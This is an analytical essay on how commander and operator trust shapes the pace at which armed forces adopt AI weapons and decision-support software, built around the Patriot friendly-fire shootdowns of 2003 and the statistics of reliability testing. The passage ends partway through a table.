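# Commander Trust and the Pace of Military AI Adoption

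## What trust in a weapon means and how it could delay adoption

Armed forces are putting artificial intelligence into weapons that can find and attack targets with little human help, and into software that recommends targets for officers to approve. After such a system is bought, a commander still has to decide to switch it on, and its operators have to decide what to do with its output. If an AI weapon outperformed people tomorrow, how long would it be before commanders used it as its designers intended, and would an even better weapon shorten the wait?

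One view is that commanders and operators would not come to trust a better weapon any faster. They learn to depend on a weapon by using it in real operations, and they learn at a human pace that better software cannot speed up. If that is right, a country with the best military AI will get less out of it, and for longer, than one would expect from the test results.

The adoption lag is the time between a weapon being technically ready and armed forces using it widely as intended. The trust lag is the part of that time spent waiting for commanders and operators to rely on the weapon. Factories also have to build it, lawyers have to review it, and units need crews and spare parts. These delays can overlap, which makes the trust lag hard to see from outside. If a unit waits two years for its launchers, and its officers need the same two years to get comfortable with the software, removing only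 one of these delays would not speed up adoption.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust, in the sense that matters here, is a person's willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain and matters. Much of the vocabulary comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by two researchers in industrial engineering. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent can be a person or a machine. They place this attitude in a sequence. A person forms beliefs about the machine, the beliefs produce the attitude, the attitude feeds an intention to use the machine, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. (Willingness sits a little nearer to intention than Lee and See would put it, but either way it comes before the behaviour.)

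Reliance is the operator's behaviour, meaning whether they accept what the system offers, override it or switch it off. It does not always match their trust in the system. An operator may trust a tracking program but work by hand because there is no time to set it up. Another may doubt the program but let it run because one person cannot track all forty objects on the screen. Lee and See list workload, perceived risk and the operator's confidence in their own skill among the factors that affect whether trust leads to reliance. A survey in which officers report high trust in a weapon is therefore weak evidence of how they will use it.

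Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. People who trust a system too much use it where they should not, and people who trust it too little leave a good tool idle. Lee and See use the term specificity for how closely trust follows the particular function and the particular moment, which matters a great deal for weapons. Software might be excellent at spotting ballistic missiles but poor at telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. A commander with a single overall level of trust in it will be wrong about both jobs. The commander also needs to trust it less once the enemy starts jamming the radar.

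Benk and Sokol (2026) object in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that people now apply the idea of calibration where there is nothing to calibrate against. Calibration presupposes a known right answer and a fixed standard for judging the system. Identifying an aircraft meets the first condition, since the object on the radar either is a friendly jet or is not, though the crew may find out too late. When a system advises on which of three bridges to attack first, there is no right answer of that sort. The concept applies best to narrow tasks like identification.

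### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its track record. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the present use is one they intended. For example, a gun system designed to protect a ship on the open sea may have a superb record and a crew that understands it well, but a commander who moves it beside a civilian air corridor has good reason to worry about purpose.

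People also infer one ground for trust from another. An officer who knows what a weapon is for can guess how well it will do the job before seeing it work. For this reason, Lee and See argue that trust need not develop in fixed stages that begin with a long record of performance. A new system has no record, so early trust in it may rest entirely on a clear statement of its purpose. They also think trust is more robust when it rests on several grounds rather than one.

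In Lee and See's model, a machine's true capability affects a user's trust only through the information the user gets from the display, from experience with the machine, and from colleagues. An engineer can improve a weapon's software overnight, but a commander's trust stays the same until the commander receives information about the improvement and believes it. The debate over the trust lag is largely about how that information can reach commanders.

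In a later review also titled *Trust in automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) examined 127 experiments on people working with automated systems and distinguished three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general inclination to trust, which exists before they hear any news of a particular system. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) apply these layers to the military, where age, personality and national culture shape dispositional trust, and stress and the nature of the task shape situational trust. They count training as a form of experience, which matters because it leaves open whether learned trust has to come from combat.

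### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

An invented example illustrates good and bad reliance. An air-defence crew uses a decision-support system, which is software that recommends targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. A fast, low object appears on the radar, and the software classifies it as a cruise missile and recommends firing. The object may be a missile or a friendly jet returning with a broken transponder, and the operator may fire or hold fire. The labels in brackets come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experimental paper on how people use AI advice.

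| | Operator follows the advice and fires | Operator rejects the advice and holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right: a missile** | The crew destroys the missile (correct adherence) | The missile hits the base (detrimental override) |
| **Advice is wrong: a friendly jet** | The crew kills its own pilot (detrimental adherence) | The jet lands safely (corrective override) |

Automation bias is following a system's wrong advice, or failing to act because the system gave no warning. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls the first an error of commission, as in the pilot's death, and the second an error of omission. The crew would make an error of omission if the missile were real and they did nothing because the software gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, rejecting a system's advice when following it would have been better, and in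 this story it leads to the loss of the base. Experimenters have produced both automation bias and algorithm aversion in the laboratory. Outside the laboratory, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003. These were cases of fratricide, meaning attacks that kill or injure one's own or allied forces.

How often a crew follows the software reveals little by itself. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these things, adopts a definition on which appropriate reliance is the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Some made-up numbers show why. Say the software is right about 95 objects in every 100, and the choice is always between firing and holding fire. A crew that follows every recommendation makes 5 mistakes. A crew that overrides every fifth recommendation out of general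 suspicion will, on average, throw away 19 right answers to catch one wrong one. It also follows the other four wrong ones, for 23 mistakes in all. A third crew overrides only six times but picks out four of the five bad recommendations, and it makes 3. The suspicious crew looks the most careful and does the worst. (Counting this way treats all mistakes as equal, and no air-defence commander does.)

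### Two people who have to trust the weapon

So far the example has had one decision-maker, the operator at the console. A commander above the operator authorises the system, sets its mode and answers for the result. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from Australian military doctrine, in which command carries responsibility, authority and accountability, while control concerns the execution of orders. The US Department of Defense's directive on weapons with autonomous functions, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also makes the distinction, placing duties on those who authorise or direct the use of such a weapon as well as on those who operate it.

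The commander's most consequential choice is the system's operating mode. The commander can require an operator to authorise each shot, or can choose supervisory control, in which the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene.

Commanders and operators base their trust on different evidence. An operator may watch hundreds of recommendations in a month and develop a feel for where the software goes wrong. A commander mostly sees reports and, occasionally, a disaster. The commander's trust therefore depends largely on the operators' judgement, on the testers, and on what other units say. Commanders also carry the blame for a fratricide, and may reasonably want more reassurance than operators do. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, also consider the trust of political leaders and the public, any of whom can hold a system back.

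Commanders who distrust a weapon delay its use mainly through the rules they set for it. A commander may permit the system to engage missiles but not aircraft, or require human approval for every shot from a weapon whose whole advantage is speed. The weapon is then officially in service but does only part of its job. Doctrine and training can make such restraint, or its opposite, standard across a whole branch of the military. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) traces how the US Army and the US Navy came to run their highly automated air-defence systems, Patriot and Aegis respectively, on very different assumptions about when to defer to the machine.

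At the console, an operator who distrusts the software may check each recommendation by hand against the raw radar picture. If the software needs five seconds and the check needs two minutes, the unit is left with a slower version of the old procedure. Balis and O'Neill describe control as the opposite of trust, and observe that people often step in even where the AI is better placed to decide. The operator may also turn the function off. The American directive requires clear procedures for activating and deactivating a system's functions, for good safety reasons, but these procedures also make it easy to leave a distrusted function off.

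After a malfunction, Konaev and colleagues note, an armed force's safety protocols determine whether the faulty system goes back into use, so an operator who trusts the system again may still have to wait for permission. Some of this delay is justified. A rule against engaging aircraft is sound if the software confuses jets with missiles, but outside observers cannot tell a justified restriction from an overcautious one.

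### The strong and the weak claim

Distrust can also reinforce itself. Lee and See explain that people do not use a system they distrust, so they learn little about what it can do, and their trust has no chance to grow. The strength of this effect depends on the kind of system. When software marks possible targets on a screen, a sceptical crew can keep working by hand and compare its marks with their own for months at no risk. With a weapon that carries out the action itself, users can observe much less until they let it act.

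The strong form of the claim about military AI treats this loop as a law. On this view, people trust a weapon only after operational experience with it. Wars, deployments and postings supply that experience at a rate that does not depend on the quality of the software, so better AI cannot shorten the lag. Improvement could even lengthen it. If an autonomous weapon has passed senior review, the American directive requires another when its algorithms change so much that they fall outside the original approval. A commander could apply the same logic in private and decide that the old version's record does not carry over to the new one.

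In the weak form, the need for experience sets only a minimum lag, and other measures can bring the actual lag down towards it. Lee and See's account supports this reading because, in addition to the loop, it describes trust that doesn't come from a person's own experience. We trust an engineer we have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession, and we can trust a machine because of its reputation. A commander might base trust on a test report, an ally's record with the same weapon, or a plain statement of what the system is for and where it fails. Balis and O'Neill suggest that limited early uses can build familiarity, and that rigorous testing may be enough to justify fielding some advanced systems whose reasoning nobody can follow.

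One well-documented case in which better evidence, training or design led a force to rely on a weapon appropriately, and sooner, would be enough to refute the strong form. The weak form is much harder to refute, but it has little practical content until someone estimates the minimum. Two weeks would hardly matter to a defence ministry, while five years could be longer than the software stays in use. Both forms also assume that armed forces wait for trust before they rely on a weapon. A force under missile attack may not wait, and its crews could then depend on the system more than its reliability justifies.

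## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, a crewed control station and several truck-mounted launchers. The computer tracks the objects the radar detects, classifies each one as an aircraft or a type of missile, and shows the result as a symbol on the operator's screen. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it.

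In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles killed three allied airmen. Writers on military automation often cite the case, rightly, as a warning against trusting a machine too much. But the history of the Army's trust in Patriot, which goes back to 1984, is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust in a weapon grows slowly with experience.

Much of what outsiders know about the Army's side comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a first-hand account but not a neutral one, because he had warned the Army years earlier, to no effect.

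### An automatic mode from a different war

Hawley asked an engineer at Patriot's main contractor where the automatic mode's logic came from. The engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once a person gave the go-ahead, the computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for Safeguard, since commanders in a nuclear war would tolerate a very high risk of error.

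Patriot works much lower, in air that friendly aircraft also use. Its automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence what the computer was doing. Some in the Army wanted to use it routinely anyway, but studies that Hawley worked on before the system entered service found the software too "brittle" for use against ordinary aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told units in its guidance not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because it already existed and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

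At this point Patriot had never fired in combat, yet the Army's official view of the automatic mode was about right. The Army based that view on how the software worked and what it was for, which Lee and See call process and purpose. Combat experience came seven years later and made the view less accurate.

### Confidence after 1991

From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles as well as aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* dates Patriot's first combat use to the 1991 Gulf War, when crews fired at Iraqi Scud missiles. The crews used automatic mode because a ballistic missile arrives too quickly for people to work through each step of the engagement.

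According to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), the Army first claimed that Patriots had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds in the Gulf War, then lowered its estimate over the following year to 79 per cent of those launched over Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. Outside assessments were far lower. Slate cites 9 per cent from the General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress, and 2 per cent from the Israeli military. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) recounts that a congressional panel put the number at no more than four of the 47. The dispute was still going in 1999, when *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, by Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, compared the Army's two official studies with the work of two MIT critics.

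The war had also produced clear warnings. One Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding attributes the failure to a software timing error that made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long. Hawley also mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in which the automatic mode misidentified friendly aircraft as threats.

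This did little to reduce the Army's confidence. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a retrospective for the Army laboratory, quotes the official investigators' description of the culture that developed: "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) The Army had prohibited automatic mode for seven years, but changed its mind because of a war that lasted about six weeks.

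Patriot's users gained their trust from operations, as the strong form of the trust-lag claim requires, and they gained it quickly, but the experience misled them. The system's success rate against Scuds was disputed, and even a perfect rate would not have shown that the software could tell a missile from a friendly jet.

In 1992, while working on another air-defence project, Hawley read the research on how people supervise automated systems and became convinced that the Army was heading for trouble. He wrote a paper applying the research to air defence and urged the people who developed Patriot and its training to be cautious, but they did not take his advice. After the shootdowns he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, and he recalls one of the investigators telling him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Before the shootdowns, a series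 of operational tests had also shown the software misclassifying objects. According to Hawley's 2007 report, the developers did not fully fix the problem and the crews' training did not cover it.

Meanwhile the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less. Training concentrated on rote drills, and inexperienced people often filled the key posts. According to an Army briefing written shortly after the 2003 campaign and summarised in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also eroded officers' skill at tracking everything else in the sky.

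Trust can therefore reinforce itself, much as distrust can. The Patriot community trusted its system and stopped developing the skills crews needed to notice its errors.

### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

The American-led coalition sent up to 40 US Patriot batteries and 22 from four other countries to the war. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

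At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, two Royal Air Force Tornado bombers were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. The second carried Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs what followed.

As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's profile of an anti-radiation missile. The profile was very broad because the programmers had based it on the many such missiles worldwide rather than on the ones Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

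The battery then sent a coded radio query, called "identification friend or foe" (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but it received no reply. The investigators concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a failed power supply that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded the settings for it.

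The crew also could not easily ask anyone else. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly jet returning home.

The Patriot crew fired, and the missile killed both airmen instantly. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence and that US Central Command, which ran the American war effort, found no negligence.

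The Ministry of Defence believed that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had taught them to engage early and trust the system. Hawley's 2007 report gives the decision time as less than ten seconds, too short to let the track develop, so the crew could have done little except accept or reject the label on the screen.

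### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq, another Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar, according to the Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody was hurt. Government Executive reported that the Patriot's crew had left it running automatically while they took cover. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, that the pilot may have mistaken the Patriot for an Iraqi system and had done the right thing.

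After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any shot. They kept batteries in automatic mode but ordered launchers put on standby, so that the computer could do everything except fire. This seemed a sensible compromise, since automatic mode made ballistic missile defence practical. It also meant that returning a launcher to "ready" could fire a missile.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. Interference between radars put a false ballistic missile track on the Patriot display. At battalion headquarters, the tactical director, the officer supervising the engagement, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the batteries to prepare. He either did not know or, under pressure, forgot that they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The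 first available launcher came to ready, and the system engaged.

The interceptors were PAC-3s, a new type that destroys a target by colliding with it and carries its own radar seeker for the last part of the flight. With no ballistic missile to find, the seeker locked on to White's aircraft. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had hit a jet.

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and prominent critic of Patriot's Gulf War record, suggested to MIT Technology Review that batteries placed close together had picked up one another's radar signals. John Pike, a defence analyst, told the magazine that the Army had never planned to operate so many so close together.

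Investigators disagreed about whether the soldiers were at fault. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, arguing that he had enough information to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight, and wrote that the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command's investigation found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. However, a spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted, according to a 2004 press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

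### Two in eleven, or two in 41,000

Hawley's 2007 report counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, nine against Iraqi missiles and two fratricides, a fratricide rate of 18 per cent. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent, because he includes the F-16, which Patriot threatened but never fired at. Hawley's count is therefore the better measure of how often Patriot fired at the wrong target.

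The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the same weapon "a substantial success" at missile defence. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight of the engagements as definite successes and the ninth as a probable one, and none of the missiles caused damage.

It also reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of major combat, more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile. This ratio explains much of the 18 per cent. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, and a test programme could easily miss a fault that rare. Because real missiles were also rare, two mistakes made up nearly a fifth of everything Patriot shot at. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the errors had stayed the same, the two fratricides would have been about 0.2 per cent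 of engagements.

How much a crew should have trusted a missile symbol therefore depended on what else was in the air, as well as on the software. The board noted that a largely automatic protocol would suit heavy missile attacks. But most of what was in the air over Iraq was friendly aircraft, so a level of trust that might have been appropriate for the war the designers had in mind was much too high.

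### The Air Force takes back the trigger

Patriot units were under the Air Force's operational control, but until April 2003 they could fire in self-defence without asking for approval. Hawley writes that after White's death the Air Force withdrew that permission, and a battery could engage only when the Air Force controlling authority specifically approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time for such a request, so in his view the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

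Confidence in Patriot that had lasted twelve years collapsed in under a fortnight, mostly among people who did not operate it. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the air-power historian Benjamin Lambeth on allied aircrews whose stress levels rose whenever they flew within a Patriot's range. Some had to release decoys, manoeuvre hard and call frantically for someone to make the battery break its lock. Patriot's success against all nine missiles did not reassure them, and it gave the Air Force little reason to think that the batteries would not target its aircraft.

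In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force retained authority over any Patriot shot. Current doctrine still gives a senior joint officer authority over engagements, but it allows that officer to delegate the authority and contains no standing rule that the Air Force must approve every Patriot shot. U.S. Air Force doctrine assigns the authority to an area air defence commander and says it should pass to the lowest practical level consistent with the rules of engagement. Under U.S. Army doctrine, air-defence units likewise fire under the joint commander's directives and whatever authority has been delegated to them.

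Recent fighting suggests a good deal of delegation. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Air Defense Focus Shifts* reported in August 2026 that the Army command responsible for air defence in the Middle East had shot down more than 1,200 missiles and drones in 14 months of fighting with Iran. An Air Force headquarters probably did not consider each one separately. Some control from above remains. In The War Zone's *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran's Barrages*, David Shank, a retired colonel who commanded a Patriot battalion, described a human decision-maker directing a lower echelon to engage a specific target. He did not say which service that person belongs to, or whether a battery may now defend itself without asking. The 2003 restriction has probably loosened, but it is unclear by how much because the engagement rules for the campaign are not public.

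### Three explanations

Hawley's 2007 report begins with what he calls undisciplined automation. Patriot's designers automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without checking whether people could do it. The Army then told crews to trust the system and gave them too little training to question it. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised a "fascination with and blind faith in technology" and called Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. As a result, the crews developed automation bias, though Hawley does not put most of the blame on them.

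Ding looks further back, to how the Army bought the software. Raytheon, the main contractor, followed a waterfall process, in which developers set the requirements, build the system and involve users only in tests near the end. By then major changes are too expensive. Ding argues that earlier contact with operators could have produced targeting software that units could adapt to the threats in their theatre. He doubts more experienced crews would have made much difference, because they would still have had very little time and information with which to overrule the computer. He finds the same development pattern behind the USS Vincennes' shootdown of an Iranian airliner in 1988.

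The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls, only one of which was mainly about Patriot. First, identification friend or foe (IFF) performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Second, air-defence systems did not share information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's operating protocol, displays and software were poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

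Ding relies heavily on Hawley, who also complains about the waterfall process, but they differ on what would have saved the aircraft. In the Tornado's case, the overly broad missile profile supports Ding, since a profile matched to Iraq's weapons might never have raised the alarm. But if the British estimate of a minute is right, Ding underrates training, because a crew that had practised recognising false alarms could have waited. Ding also attributes the IFF failure to Raytheon's technology, whereas the British investigators found a fault in the Tornado's own transponder. Too much trust was one of several causes, and it mattered because it removed the last check after the others had failed.

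Trust explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well. Commanders were already wary by then, which is why the launchers were on standby. The tactical director gave an order without realising that it would let the computer fire, so he was not deferring to its judgement about when to fire. Ding accepts that the false tracks in this case were hard to foresee during development, and no designer could have tested a procedure that units had improvised only days earlier. A clearer display of the current mode or more practice with it might have helped, but telling the crew to trust the system less would not have.

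For Patriot itself, the board mainly recommended more operator involvement and control. The Army moved in that direction. *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley's article in the Armed Forces Journal, describes a new setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement and serves the same purpose as the standby launchers without their drawbacks. The Army also added false alarms like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications.

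Hawley doubts that operators can carry this responsibility without much deeper expertise. People are bad at watching a screen for hours and then intervening correctly within seconds. The general who asked for the laboratory's inquiry described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that crews must build trust gradually through experience, but the Army made this difficult by moving people out of their posts before they became proficient. His team demonstrated more demanding training with an operational unit and got good results. Units could then buy extra training equipment, but the Army did little to change how it taught.

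In 2006 the Army tested a major software upgrade meant to correct many of the problems from Iraq. According to Hawley's 2007 report, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still far too common in the test, and the unit's training was again inadequate. As late as 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. Commanders therefore had test results that justified restricting the Patriot for at least part of those fourteen years. To an outsider, the restrictions could look like a long trust lag, because the weapon had stopped every missile it faced in Iraq.

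## The case that trust can only grow with experience

After more than 35 years of work on Patriot, Hawley concluded that trust in an automated weapon must be "developed incrementally on the basis of experience" and "will always be situation-specific". Crews have to work with a system to learn when they can rely on it and when they should check its output more closely.

Hawley offers this as a rule for armed forces to follow, and the US Army broke it when it told crews to trust Patriot without question. People can come to trust a weapon quickly and for poor reasons. The experience view is therefore strongest as a claim about calibrated trust: people learn where a weapon works and fails only through long exposure to it, and a careful force will hold the weapon back until its people have learned this.

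Jeff Druce, who develops explanation tools for military AI at the contractor Charles River Analytics, put this more bluntly in JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025). He thinks the slowdown may come from people's readiness rather than the technology's, because "People don't use things they don't trust." That is too simple for air defence. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) cite research in which operators avoided systems they distrusted when they had a choice, but they add that air-defence crews must use the system the Army gives them. Any delay therefore comes mostly from the crews' commanders.

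### Learning where a system fails

The hard part of an operator's job is recognising when the software is wrong. Hawley thinks people learn this through long hands-on practice with "tough cases". Hawley and colleagues cite the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours, or about two years of full-time effort, to become an entry-level expert at any complex activity. Other researchers they cite put it at 10,000 hours. In 2006 a US Patriot officer could qualify to control engagements after about eight months. An Israeli officer needed at least 31 months to qualify fully for the same post, and American air traffic controllers needed 28 to 40.

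Better software may lengthen this apprenticeship rather than shorten it. Trainees on a manual system can start with simple situations and work up to difficult ones. An automated system often does the work itself until something goes wrong, so trainees have no easy stage to learn from. Software that filters the radar picture can also hide the cues a novice would use to learn to judge its advice.

But the 5,000 hours are supervised practice with feedback, and the Israeli trainees did much of theirs on simulators. Hawley and colleagues insist that time at a job alone does not make people good at it. Their evidence supports the claim that expertise takes years, but gives little reason to think those years have to include combat. An army could shorten the wait by giving its crews more and better practice each month.

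Dangerous errors are also rare, and they become rarer as software improves. An operator who sees 200 recommendations a month will see ten errors a month if the software is wrong one time in 20, and will soon know what they look like. If it is wrong one time in 1,000, an error appears every five months on average. At one in 10,000, the average wait is over four years, and the operator may well have left before seeing one.

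In the meantime, the operator may stop monitoring the system. Hawley and colleagues cite findings that the more reliable automation is, the more harm its failures do, because a long run of successes makes people complacent. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a commentary from the US Army War College, draws on John Zerilli and colleagues to make the same point, that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable. This is the best argument that better AI could slow the growth of calibrated trust, rather than merely fail to speed it up.

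Testers can partly solve this problem by deliberately looking for errors. Hawley and colleagues want them to push a system past its working limits and tell crews what they find. They cite research suggesting that people can manage imperfect automation if someone warns them what goes wrong and why. But they are not sure that even well-prepared operators could apply such warnings under pressure. Testers can also warn crews only about the faults they have found.

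### Crews who leave and software that changes

Armed forces move people from post to post, and Hawley complained that Patriot crews left before they were proficient. In a hypothetical unit where operators need 28 months to become proficient and stay for 36, each operator provides eight months of proficient work. If arrivals are spread evenly, fewer than a quarter of the unit's operators are proficient at any time. If postings last only 24 months, no operator becomes proficient before leaving.

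Some of this learning carries over. American air traffic controllers start on-the-job training again when they move to another centre, but experienced ones may get through it faster. Armed forces could also fix the rotation problem, though by changing personnel policy rather than by improving the AI. The US Army lets its warrant officer pilots fly for their whole careers, and Hawley and colleagues want it to develop air-defence operators in a similar way.

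The software also changes, and a track record, meaning the count of uses and failures from which people judge a system's reliability, belongs to a particular version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that tests support a reliability claim only if testers ran them on the same version of the software. Engineers can sometimes argue that results from an old version apply to a new one, but this is probably infeasible with machine learning, because nobody can explain the models well enough to show what an update left unchanged. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons similarly requires appropriate testing of any change made after a weapon's initial operational testing, to check that it has not weakened critical safety features.

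Updates may soon come quickly. A memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself, orders officials to arrange with AI companies for the latest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. Officials must also eliminate "blockers" in testing and certification. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts this with the 18 months Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available on its top-secret government cloud. The order covers general-purpose models rather than missile guidance, but the same memorandum plans AI agents for decision support from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", so such models could end up recommending targets.

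If a commander wants a year of clean operation before relaxing the rules, and a new model arrives every month, the requirement is never met. Faster progress would then mean a longer trust lag. This assumes that each update erases the previous record, which is too strict. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a study of self-driving cars, distinguish minor changes from thorough retraining. They also point out that a simple safety subsystem, built without machine learning, could keep the overall failure rate low and roughly steady while the AI around it changes. A weapon could have one too, such as a fixed rule against firing into a marked air corridor.

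The value of an old record after a change depends on what the assessor can show about the change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. The software stays the same, and the assessor is 90 per cent sure that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter trials count for as much as about 120 summer ones. They leave changes to the software itself for later work. A commander with a newly trained model would first need grounds for believing it was no worse than the old one.

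### How many trials it takes

Suppose a weapon fails with probability p each time a crew uses it. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough clean trials that a weapon with rate p would have had only a 5 per cent chance of producing them:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the number of trials needed is about 3/p. Showing with 95% confidence that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The exact number is 2,995, which matches the result in the documentation of reliability, a software package for engineers.

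Zhao and colleagues explain that confidence, in this technical sense, describes how hard the test would be for a bad system to pass. It does not mean that this particular weapon has a 95 per cent probability of being good enough. The wording of the American directive has moved in a similar direction. Scharre (2023) noted that the latest revision no longer calls for testing and training to "ensure" that weapons meet its requirements, only to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. He called this a softer requirement, but no finite number of trials could have met the old one.

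Trials accumulate slowly in combat. If all 11 US Patriot engagements of 2003 had been without error, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 24 per cent. The Army's 1,200 or so shootdowns in the recent fighting with Iran averaged about 86 a month. If a single version of the software had controlled every engagement in a month, and all were without error, that month's record would rule out failure rates above about 3.4 per cent. If the software were updated monthly, the count would restart with each update.

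Those figures depend on what counts as a trial. If the worry is fratricide, every friendly aircraft that the software detects and correctly leaves alone is a trial as well. Coalition aircraft in 2003 flew at a rate of 3,000 sorties in little more than two days. No single battery saw them all, but the example shows that the time needed depends on how often trials occur. A weapon that can track and classify aircraft without firing may collect its 3,000 trials quickly.

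### What a better system gains

Under the 3/p rule, the length of the test depends on the standard and level of confidence the tester chooses, not on how reliable the weapon is. A more reliable weapon is more likely to pass, as the table shows for a test of 3,000 trials with no failures allowed. The last column assumes that engineers attempt a repair and restart the count after each failure, but that their repairs don't change the failure rate.

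| True failure rate | Chance of passing first time | Average trials needed to get 3,000 clean ones in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 19,100 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 7,000 |
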